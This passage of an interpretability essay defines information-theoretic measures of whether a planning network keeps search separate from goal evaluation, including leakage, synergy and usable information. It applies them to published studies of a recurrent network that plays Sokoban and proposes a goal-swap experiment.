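Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, define mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

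I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*)

Mutual information is 0 exactly when the two variables are independent, as *M* and *G* are here. Conditional mutual information, I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = H(*X* | *Z*) − H(*X* | *Y*, *Z*), measures how much learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X* when *Z* is already known.

Detecting the goal information in the merged network requires conditional mutual information. The network's hidden unit holds *P* = *M* × *G*, which is +1 half of the time whatever the goal, so the plain mutual information I(*P*; *G*) is 0. But *P* and the layout *M* together determine the goal, so I(*P*; *G* | *M*) = 1 bit.

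### Leakage

Leakage is the information about the goal in the component credited with search, for someone who knows the layout:

leakage = I(*S*; *G* | *M*)

Here *S* is the search component's activations. The reverse quantity, I(*E*; *M* | *G*), measures how much information the evaluating component *E* provides about the layout *M* once the goal *G* is known.

In the separate network, *S* = *m* and *E* = *g*, and both quantities are 0. In the merged network, the same unit has to serve as both *S* and *E*, and both quantities are 1 bit, the maximum with two goals and two layouts.

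If we tilt the axes of the separate network by an angle θ, the reading along the search axis is *m* cos θ + *g* sin θ. Given *m*, this has two possible values, which differ by 2 sin θ. The values are distinct at any tilt above 0 and up to 90 degrees, so a precise enough reading reveals the goal, and leakage is 1 bit. Leakage is therefore the same at a tilt of 0.01 degrees as at 90 degrees, where the goal unit is mistaken for the search unit.

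Noise makes the measure gradual. If each reading includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, leakage becomes

1 − E[log₂(1 + e^(−2*a*(*a* + *z*)))], with *a* = sin θ / σ

where *z* is a standard normal variable and E is the average over it. With σ = 0.5 and a tilt of 10 degrees, the two possible values are only 0.35 apart. Someone guessing the goal from the noisy reading would be right about 64% of the time, and leakage is about 0.08 bits.

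| Tilt | Leakage without noise (bits) | Leakage with σ = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 5° | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10° | 1 | 0.08 |
| 22.5° | 1 | 0.33 |
| 45° | 1 | 0.72 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.91 |

By symmetry, the reverse quantity has the same values.

The hidden layer as a whole carries 2 bits about the layout and goal at every angle, because rotations are invertible. With noise of σ = 0.5, it carries 1.83 bits at every angle, as long as the noise is equally strong in all directions. This total doesn't depend on the basis, so it gives no evidence about separation. Leakage does depend on the basis, so a leakage figure means little unless the researcher specifies the axes.

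One could search for the axes with the lowest leakage, provided that *S* still has to predict the layout. Without that condition, the search would settle on an empty component, which leaks nothing. For the network whose units hold (*m* + *g*)/√2 and (*m* − *g*)/√2, the search would find the diagonals and reduce leakage to 0. For the merged network with a spare unit, which holds *p* and *g*, the best straight axis is *p* + *g*, which is 0 whenever red is on the right and 2*g* whenever red is on the left. It identifies the layout perfectly but also reveals the goal half of the time, so it leaks half a bit. A reader that is allowed to multiply the two units gets *m* by itself, with no leakage. As with IIA, the result depends on which maps are permitted.

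Some leakage may also be useful to the planner. If a network saves effort by examining only the lines likely to serve its goal, its choice of lines reveals that goal, just as the candidate moves from Stockfish's endgame tables do.

### The noise model

Without noise, the fork's leakage is either 0 or 1 bit at every angle, and noiseless networks in general have this problem. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) studied the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that, in networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, it is infinite for continuous inputs and almost always equal to the entropy of the inputs for discrete ones. Training does not change this mutual information, because such a network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

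Earlier studies had nonetheless reported that this information falls during training. They had sorted each neuron's output into bins before calculating it, and Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to the binning. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the estimates approached the constant 12 bits as the bins shrank. The estimates from coarser bins had fallen because the activations for inputs of the same class were clustering more tightly.

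To fix this, they made noise part of the network, adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. Too much noise reduces accuracy. A network for recognising handwritten digits made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

The same check works at the fork. With noise of σ = 0.5 on each hidden unit, the separate network picks the wrong branch about 4% of the time, which is arguably tolerable. With σ = 1 it picks the wrong branch 27% of the time, so low leakage at that noise level would be weak evidence of separation. For a 10-degree tilt, with the same network and axes throughout, leakage is 0.85 bits at σ = 0.1, 0.08 at σ = 0.5 and 0.02 at σ = 1.

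The measured leakage also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying both hidden units by 10 and shrinking the output weights to compensate doesn't change the network's behavior. But noise of 0.5 is then small relative to the activations, and the leakage at 10 degrees rises from 0.08 bits to almost 1. Researchers who report leakage should therefore state the noise relative to the spread of the activations, and preferably how well the network works with that noise.

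### Synergy in the action

The calculations so far have concerned hidden units. At the output, an action that depends jointly on layout and goal does not necessarily mean that the network has mixed search with evaluation.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, provided the tool for such an analysis, partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. Two are unique, one for each source. Redundant information is available from either source alone, and synergistic information only from both together. For the action *A* at the fork, the parts have to satisfy three equations:

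I(*A*; *M*) = redundant + unique to *M*

I(*A*; *G*) = redundant + unique to *G*

I(*A*; *M*, *G*) = redundant + unique to *M* + unique to *G* + synergistic

Left and right are equally common for each layout and for each goal, so neither the layout nor the goal alone predicts the action, and the first two totals are 0. The layout and the goal together determine the action, so the third total is 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the whole bit is synergistic. Williams and Beer use the same function, exclusive-or, as their example of pure synergy.

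The separate and merged networks take the same actions, so both have 1 bit of synergy at the output. Synergy also appears outside the fork, because any agent that responds sensibly to its goal will go to different places for the same goal in different layouts, so its action depends on the combination of goal and layout. Synergy at the output is therefore a sign that the agent is competent, but it doesn't show whether the agent's search and evaluation are entangled.

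The decomposition might be more useful inside the network, but the result there depends on how redundancy is defined. Williams and Beer define it as the average, over the target's possible values, of the least information that any source provides about each value. In the separate network, with the two hidden units as sources and the full state (*m*, *g*) as the target, each unit provides 1 bit about every state, so the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. It gives this redundancy even though one unit holds only the layout and the other only the goal, because it compares amounts of information regardless of whether the sources provide the same information.

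*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to Harder and colleagues, who required the redundancy in such a case to equal the mutual information between the sources. Under that rule, as one would hope, the separate network has no redundancy or synergy, and each unit has 1 bit of unique information.

A researcher could describe the two units in the network with tilted units as thoroughly entangled or not entangled at all, depending on the definition of redundancy. The target is the goal, *g*. The unit (*m* + *g*)/√2 reveals *g* when *m* = *g* and is 0 otherwise, while (*m* − *g*)/√2 reveals *g* only when *m* ≠ *g*. Each unit alone provides half a bit about the goal, and the two together provide 1 bit. By Williams and Beer's definition, half a bit is redundant and half a bit is synergistic. Another definition, based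 on Gács–Körner common information, counts information as redundant only if it follows from a variable that one can work out exactly from either unit alone. Here that variable is whether *m* equals *g*, which by itself provides no information about the goal. This definition therefore gives half a bit unique to each unit and no synergy.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. A better definition may not settle the matter, because Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no definition can have all three of the following properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, relabelling the values changes nothing, and a chain rule holds, by which information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first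 is known. Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, instead define synergy as the distance between the true probabilities and the nearest combination of models in which only one source informs the target. This also gives 1 bit for the action at the fork. For measuring separation, leakage has the advantage of not needing any definition of redundancy.

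### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information includes everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could work out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. The mutual information between the messages and the sender's plans is high because the messages in principle determine the plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns nothing about them.

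Xu and colleagues therefore specify a family 𝒱 of permitted readers. Each reader *f* takes *x*, or no input (∅), and returns a probability for every value of *y*. Usable information is the improvement that the input allows:

H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any reader in 𝒱 achieves

I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y* | ∅) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible reader, this equals mutual information.

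A conditional version defines usable leakage as how much better a reader can predict the goal from the layout and *S* than from the layout alone. A logistic reader adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. In the tilted case, it can subtract the layout's share of *S* and magnify what remains, so with unlimited weights it recovers the whole bit at any tilt. If no weight may exceed 5, usable leakage is 0.06 bits at 1 degree, 0.49 at 10 degrees and 0.99 at 90. Capping the weights therefore makes measured leakage increase with the tilt, as adding noise does, but without disturbing the network.

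Logistic readers fail on the merged network because recovering *g* from *p* and *m* requires multiplying them, which no weighted sum can do. Usable leakage is therefore 0 bits, although the true leakage is 1 bit. If the readers can multiply, usable leakage rises to 1 bit. So a low value means either that the search component contains little information about the goal or that the readers are too weak to find it.

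Processing can also increase usable information. If a later layer computed *p* × *m*, a logistic reader could recover the goal directly from the result. Mutual information cannot increase this way, by the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these facts are consistent because processing only makes existing information easier to use. In a planner, usable leakage may therefore rise from one layer to the next even though no new information about the goal has entered the search component.

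### Scoring a whole layer for modularity

A real layer has many units, and researchers often want one number for all of them. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, built such a score from quantities of the same kind as leakage. For each neuron *z* and each variable *s*, they calculate the information that the neuron carries about the variable given all the other variables, and divide it by the uncertainty that those other variables leave. This puts every value *C* between 0 and 1. For each neuron they then take the largest *C* as a share of the sum of its *C*s, average the shares over all the neurons, and rescale:

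score = (average share − 1/*d*) / (1 − 1/*d*)

where *d* is the number of variables. The score is 1 if every neuron is informative about only one variable and 0 if each neuron is equally informative about all of them.

At the fork, *d* = 2. The separate network's units have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the score is 1. The merged unit has (1, 1), which gives a share of one half and a score of 0. Reading the separate network at a 10-degree tilt without noise also gives 0, because either variable can be recovered exactly from each axis once the other variable is known. With noise of 0.5, the values are about 0.91 and 0.08 and the score is 0.83.

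Dorrell and colleagues also use a linear version, based on usable information, for networks that have to read the variables from the layer linearly. The output of such a network cannot use information that the layer encodes non-linearly.

A planner can have a low score and still be easy to retarget, because the score measures each neuron separately. For example, the network with units (*m* + *g*)/√2 and (*m* − *g*)/√2 scores 0 unless someone rotates its axes first.

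A simpler measure is the mutual information between two groups of neurons, without reference to any variables. Tomoda and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, to remember two independent bits or to separate two mixed signals, while penalising mutual information between two halves of the network. The halves took on different functions and the networks still performed well. The specialisation appeared in the neurons' activity before it appeared in the connections between them.

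Low mutual information between two groups does not guarantee that one searches and the other evaluates. The merged network with a spare unit is a counterexample, because the mutual information between *p* and *g* is 0.

### Whether a level of description predicts its own future

All these measures presuppose a choice of variables, such as *M* and *G*. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, offer a way to test the choice itself for systems that change over time. Let *X* be the detailed process, for instance all of a network's activations from step to step, and let *Z* be a coarser description computed from it. *Z* is informationally closed if

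I(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = I(past of *X*; future of *Z*)

for futures of every length. In other words, someone who wants to predict the coarse variables gains nothing from the finer detail. The comparison is with software: the value of *c* after the command *c* = *a* + *b* depends on *a* and *b* and not on the state of individual transistors.

Suppose the agent at the fork chooses repeatedly. A coin toss sets a new goal each time, and the two items swap sides whenever the agent takes the red one. The pair (*m*, *g*) is informationally closed. The next layout is reversed if the agent wants red now and unchanged otherwise, and nothing else in the network improves the prediction. The layout alone is not closed, because the next layout also depends on what the agent wanted. The layout's own past provides 0 bits about the next layout, while the full state provides 1 bit.

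Leakage in this network is still 0, since the search unit holds only *m* at every step. The layout fails the test because the agent's goal affects the world through its actions, not because the network has mixed the two variables. Informational closure is therefore a sensible requirement for the whole set of variables in a causal model, but not for the search component alone.

Passing the test can also be uninformative. In this example, the goal alone is closed only because a coin toss is equally unpredictable from any description. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise always passes, and that two copies of the same process count as two closed levels. To detect both cases, they compare the smallest machines that predict each level as well as that level's past allows. Noise gives a machine with one state, and copies give identical machines.

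They also prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, which means that the coarse level contains every distinction that matters for its own future. The result supports claims about interventions only if the researcher observes the whole system. If something outside the recordings influences both the network and its surroundings, closure is only the best guess the data allow.

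### Estimating leakage in a large layer

We know every probability at the fork, but in a trained planner researchers have to estimate leakage from a sample of runs, and *S* may consist of hundreds of activations. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a rough argument for why this is hard. If the activations range over a width *A* and the probabilities vary on a scale *a*, covering *K* dimensions takes far more than (*A*/*a*)^*K* samples. With ten dimensions and a ratio of 10, that means far more than 10 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same exponential growth in the number of samples needed. They needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within 10% of the plotted range, although in practice their estimates stopped changing after about 4 million.

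The errors tend to lie in one direction, which depends on the method. *MIST* (2025) found that a standard method based on distances between neighbouring samples gives values that are too low in medium and high dimensions. Using it to measure leakage would make a planner look more separate than it is. Sorting the activations into bins and counting gives values that are too high, because a small sample always contains some accidental patterns. With 1,000 runs and 50 equally filled bins, a search component with no leakage would appear to leak about 0.07 bits, nearly as much as the real leakage at a 10-degree tilt. A researcher can estimate this bias by shuffling the goals among runs with the same layout, which destroys any real leakage, and repeating the calculation.

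Estimators that train a neural network can handle more dimensions, but Abdelaleem and colleagues stress that they usually give no indication of when they fail. They found that such estimators can be reliable if the dependence between the two variables involves only a few underlying dimensions, even when the data have many. In one set of artificial tests, 256 samples were enough for variables with 500 dimensions. Their procedure repeats the estimate on parts of the data to see whether it drifts with sample size, and adds a confidence interval. A planner with a few goals may well have the low-dimensional dependence these estimators need, though one would have to check.

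Usable information is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for sufficiently simple families of readers, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* samples. Their bound for linear readers depends on the norm of the activation vectors, not directly on the number of units.

If the experimenter assigns the goals, H(*G* | *M*) is known exactly. The experimenter can then train a classifier to predict the goal from *M* and *S*, measure the average −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct goal on new runs, and subtract that from H(*G* | *M*). Apart from sampling error, the result never exceeds the true leakage. A result of 0.4 bits therefore means that the search component contains at least about 0.4 bits of information about the goal, but a result of 0 doesn't rule out leakage, because a better classifier might still detect some.

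### Goals and layouts that go together

In natural data, some goals are more common in some layouts than in others. If the wanted item is on the left in 90% of runs, then *m* = *g* in 90% of runs, and the separate network's search unit has 0.53 bits of plain mutual information with the goal even though it holds only *m*. Conditioning on the layout removes this shared information, and leakage is again 0.

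But conditioning also lowers the maximum possible leakage. Knowing the layout now leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so the merged network's leakage falls from 1 bit to 0.47 with no change in its weights. Dorrell and colleagues divide by the remaining uncertainty, which brings the value back to 1. If the wanted item is always on the left, no uncertainty remains, so even a component that copied the goal would have zero leakage, and the ratio would be 0/0.

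Correlations during training can change the network itself. Dorrell and colleagues studied linear networks that have to reproduce their input variables while keeping all activations non-negative and using as little energy as possible. A neuron that mixes two variables needs a constant added to its output to stay non-negative. If both variables can reach their minimum together, that constant has to be *b*₁ + *b*₂, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the constants that two separate neurons would need. Since (*b*₁ + *b*₂)² is greater than *b*₁² + *b*₂², the separate neurons use less energy. If the two minima never coincide, mixing can save energy.

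Which combinations occur therefore matters more than how strongly the variables correlate. For *m* and *g*, the theorem predicts a separate code if all four combinations are equally common and a mixed one if training leaves out any of them. Non-linear networks showed a similar pattern. In one experiment, a network had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing combinations from a corner of the range mixed the two variables in the hidden neurons, but removing them along the diagonal did not.

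A planner trained without certain combinations of goal and layout may therefore have a real overlap between search and evaluation that no choice of test inputs would remove. Training on all combinations might prevent this overlap, at least in networks with similar constraints.

### Information that the network does not use

Leakage counts information whether or not it influences anything. Suppose the search component of the separate network also contains a copy of *g* with no outgoing connections. Leakage is then 1 bit, the maximum, but flipping the real goal unit still redirects the agent exactly as before.

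Unused information of this kind is common in trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it may be left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but replacing these activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations into learned features and ranked them by their weight in a probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features with the most weight in the probe had little effect on the choice.

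*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) describes a statistical attempt to exclude unused information. Its measure, relay information, counts only the information that the input, the output and a chosen set of neurons all share, given the state of the remaining neurons. For the separate network's goal unit, this is the mutual information between *G* and *A* given the other unit, minus the mutual information that remains when the goal unit is also known. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is correct. If the layer also contains an unconnected copy of *g*, that copy has a relay information of 0, which is also correct.

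But the real goal unit now has 0 too, because knowing the copy is enough to know the goal. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that redundant sets of neurons can defeat their search for the important ones, though they do not expect such sets to be prominent in many networks. Telling the goal unit from its copy requires an intervention, because the two always hold the same number and no calculation on recorded activations can distinguish them.

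## What the measures say about a network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have extensively edited a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and found where its plan is and how the plan grows, but they have not tested for a separate goal.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each training level has four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 for every step.

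The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels. Each layer applies the same kernels to every square. These are small grids of weights that combine the activations of the square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves.

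Training was model-free, so nobody gave the network a model of the game or trained it to predict the next position, but it still behaves as though it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released a DRC with 1.29 million parameters. It solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, and 4.7 percentage points more when it had to wait six steps before moving. Without the wait, the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step lowers its score. The wait eliminated about three-quarters of these early circles, so most of them probably give the agent time to plan.

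### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC and used two kinds of probe on it. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". Each probe takes only a layer's 32 activations for that square as input, so it has little scope to compute a route by itself.

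The predictions, drawn on the level, form paths that connect boxes to targets. These paths grow from both ends, and the network often replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. Longer routes take longer to plan. In levels where an obvious first push would seal off a corridor, the agent solved at least half without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) used the agent probes on newer recurrent networks and found that their plans also develop over several moves.

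To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. Each probe has a vector for every possible answer, and adding that vector to a square's activations pushes the network toward representing that answer. They added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

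| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random baseline for the agent's path is unstable. At the third layer, its standard deviation across five sets of random vectors was 37.9 points, so some random edits must have worked often. The baseline for boxes at that layer had a standard deviation of only 5.4 points, which makes the box result more convincing.

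An edit counted as successful only if the agent still put every box on a target, so all the successful edits changed the agent's route without changing its objective.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, using edits that set a probe's output more precisely. Edits with their box probe redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if the edit worked in any direction that did not get the box stuck. For the agent probe, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

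They also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, and used it to edit the network's activations. This is the closest anyone has come to editing a goal in this network. The edits worked in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% on a looser count. The success rate might be low because the network has no separate variable for its next target, or because each edit changed only one square. As the researchers point out, activations at other squares could still have contradicted the new value.

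### Single channels that hold the plan

In a later study, *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that one can read the released network's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many represent a single direction of movement. A box-right channel, for example, responds strongly at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Twenty channels represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37 channels, 8 represent the next move, 8 mostly mark targets, and 21 have unclear meanings.

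Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover the 40 after that. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

The researchers tested which channels carry the plan from move to move by clearing the stored state of one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Group size explains only part of the difference, since clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3%.

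This result is weak evidence about where the network represents the goal. Most of the channels that mark targets are among the 37, but the targets are visible in every observation, so the network can refill these channels after each clearing. The test detects information that the network has to store, which doesn't include the targets' locations.

Using 10,000 moves from ordinary play, the researchers also edited channels to make the agent choose a different action. The last two rows give the 2024 probes' scores on the more generous count.

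| What the edit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, after pooling over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The next-move channels are one step from the output, so their high scores are unsurprising. For boxes, the path channels do slightly better than the probe, but the margins of error, 2.1 and 2.5 points, overlap. The gap is much wider for the agent's movements. The 53.2% probably understates the effect of the agent channels, because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

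Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes score lower because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Single channels therefore seem to be good axes for reading this network's plan, and there is less need to search over rotations here than in a network that spreads each variable over many units.

### How the plan grows

The network's first layers, which encode the image of the level, start short path fragments at the boxes, the targets and the agent, and fixed kernels then extend them. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel passes activation one square to the right, and the backward kernel passes it one square to the left. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. A path can therefore grow forward from a box and backward from a target until the two parts meet. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*,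 the 2026 version of the study, describes these kernels as part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes a position.

The same kernels also erase paths. Where a path runs into a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the path until another branch can take over. When the researchers forced the activations at one such wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

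If two directions compete at the same square, their short-term channels inhibit each other and the stronger suppresses the weaker. Removing the connections between these channels left both routes active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed this competition.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value, partly because they could not find the values of individual plans. They looked for these values by using probes to predict the output of the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. A probe that read the whole grid explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this output. Probes that read one square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and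 the researchers saw no sign that their readings were the values of different plans. The later study suggests that they did not find these values because the values that decide between routes are the path activations themselves.

### One number for plan and value

A path activation's channel and position specify a move, and its strength helps determine whether the network keeps that move over competing ones. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activation to a Q function, which estimates how good it is to take a given action in a given state. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the kernels spread both along the paths.

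Because of this shared coding, an observer cannot always tell from the activation alone whether a move is impossible or merely useless. Activation for pushing a box right may be low because a wall blocks the box, which is a fact about the layout, or because the route leads to no target, which depends on the goal.

The preference for short routes is even harder to isolate. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a true Q function would give longer routes lower values, but the path activations do not appear to include this penalty. The network usually chooses short routes because a kernel extends a path by only one square at a time, so the shorter path tends to connect first and then suppresses the alternatives.

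The researchers tested this explanation with a box that could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose last stretch happened to have a stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short path. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly each path connected rather than on its total length.

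An engineer who wanted to remove this agent's preference for short routes would therefore find no stored penalty for long routes to set to zero, because the preference is in the same kernels that do the searching. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for one large level got stuck in a loop. Adjusting these weights to change what the agent prefers could easily change how well it searches.

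The critic takes the length of the planned paths into account, probably by counting their squares. But a separate output determines the moves, so editing the critic's estimate would not change the agent's route. Similarly, the estimate from Leela's value head can conflict with the move Leela plays.

### Which causal model this fits

The path channels combine plan and score in a single number. Of the three rival causal models, this seems to fit the merged one best, but it doesn't rule out the separated one, which also contains scores. Choosing between them depends on whether any earlier part of the computation represents the goal separately.

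A more detailed description of the DRC does show a split. The kernels, which are the same for every level, encode how pushes move boxes, while the destinations come from the target squares in the current observation. The same kernels extend paths from targets anywhere on the grid. Bush and colleagues found that the network could still connect boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and that it planned routes even in levels with no agent.

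Earlier work at FAR AI, the organisation behind both Taufeeque studies, found the same kind of split in a simpler network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that the network learned to fill in a maze's dead ends, which leaves the path between two given squares. The network works for any pair of endpoints, but for no other kind of goal.

The separated model could fit the DRC if the goal variable ranges over destinations, because these come from the observation and the kernels stay the same. If the variable ranges over objectives, such as keeping boxes off the targets or taking the longest route, there is nothing to swap, because the only objective the network has ever had is built into the same weights that produce its plans.

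The heuristics model, which has a separate rule for every goal, fits poorly if the goals are destinations, because the network uses the same set of kernels for all of them. But some of the search does look like heuristics. When a box and a target are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart, paths tend to grow toward them instead of spreading in every direction. Moving the agent by one square can also change the selected plan for no apparent reason.

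Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. *Pacing outside the box*, an earlier account of FAR AI's work on the DRC, was more cautious and said that the network plans but may not behave as a utility maximizer. The newer evidence for planning is much stronger, but it does not show that the network would plan equally well for another objective.

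### A test of separation for this network

The edits so far set the contents of the plan by writing a direction into a square, and the agent follows that direction. An interchange intervention on a goal variable would instead copy a destination from another run and leave the network to find the route. None of the Sokoban studies reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for such a variable, or an estimate of leakage.

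Test levels could reproduce the fork. Three boxes are already on their targets. The fourth stands between a left and a right corridor, and the remaining target is at square A or square B. Let *g* be +1 if the target is at A and −1 if it is at B. Let *m* be +1 if the left corridor leads to A and the right one to B, and −1 if they lead the other way. The correct first push is *m* × *g*, where +1 means left. The corridors need enough room for the agent to get behind the box at every turn.

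The network should solve all four versions of a level without help, so that poor play cannot explain a failed swap. Arghal and colleagues imposed a similar condition when they copied activations between runs of a language model, where the agent or its goal had moved from one run to the other. They used only pairs of runs in which the model acted optimally both times and no action was optimal in both.

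Four channels are good candidates for the goal variable. With layers numbered from 0, as in the 2025 study, they are:

- **L2H17**, which marks target squares with an F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, of 97.8%.
- **L2H7**, which marks boxes and targets that the agent has yet to match, with an F1 score of 92.8%.
- **L1H10**, which responds to targets, boxes and the agent's future positions. Removing it made a difference in 18 of 20 levels.
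- **L0H6**, which responds positively to targets and negatively to boxes and the agent.

The experimenter should swap all four channels together, since any left unchanged could preserve the old destination. Copying only the activations for squares A and B would be safest, because other parts of these channels may carry the source's plan. For instance, L2H17 also responds to squares that boxes will cross, at about −0.3, compared with 0.75 for targets. Many channels are also shifted by a square or two relative to the level, so the experimenter must correct for this before copying.

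Both runs can start with six steps of waiting, which keeps them synchronised for 18 ticks. The experimenter copies the activations at every tick, then keeps writing the last values until the agent pushes the fourth box. The result to record is the direction of that push and, later, whether the box reaches the new destination. Three outcomes are especially informative:

| Source compared with base | Channels hold a separate destination | Channels carry the source's plan | Channels have no effect |
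|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout, same goal | Same push | Same push | Same push |
| Same layout, other goal | Opposite push | Opposite push | Same push |
| Other layout, same goal | Same push | Opposite push | Same push |
| Other layout, other goal | Opposite push | Same push | Same push |

If all four kinds of pair are equally common, IIA is 100% for the first outcome and 50% for each of the others, so the experimenter should report each row separately. Rotated copies of one level would add less evidence than newly designed levels.

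A failed swap would be ambiguous. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, none of 456 swaps at a single layer changed the model's action, but this may only mean that the relevant information was also present elsewhere. The DRC has the same problem. Every layer receives the encoded observation at every tick, and some path channels detect targets in it directly, so the base's own target would keep starting paths after the swap.

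The experimenter could also replace that part of the encoded observation. But if the swap worked only then, it would be little different from moving the target in the image, which any competent player can handle. Even the merged network at the fork passes every swap of the goal at its input.

An estimate of leakage depends on which activations count as search. The full set of path channels is a poor choice because a finished plan ends at the target, so it reveals the goal in any network that plans well. The path activations around the fourth box during the first few ticks would be more informative, because the path from the target has not yet reached that area. If the search spreads into both corridors whatever the goal, these activations carry no information about the goal beyond the layout, and leakage is 0. If the search heads for the target from the start, leakage could approach 1 bit.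 The encoder covers four squares in each direction, so with a nearby target some of this information could be present from the first tick.

An experimenter can estimate the usable leakage at each tick by assigning the target to A or B at random in each layout and testing a logistic reader with capped weights on new level designs. The same method can measure how much the four target channels reveal about the layout once the goal is known. Over the whole grid, they probably reveal some information, because L2H17 responds to the squares that boxes will cross.

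## Testing whether a planner can be given a new goal

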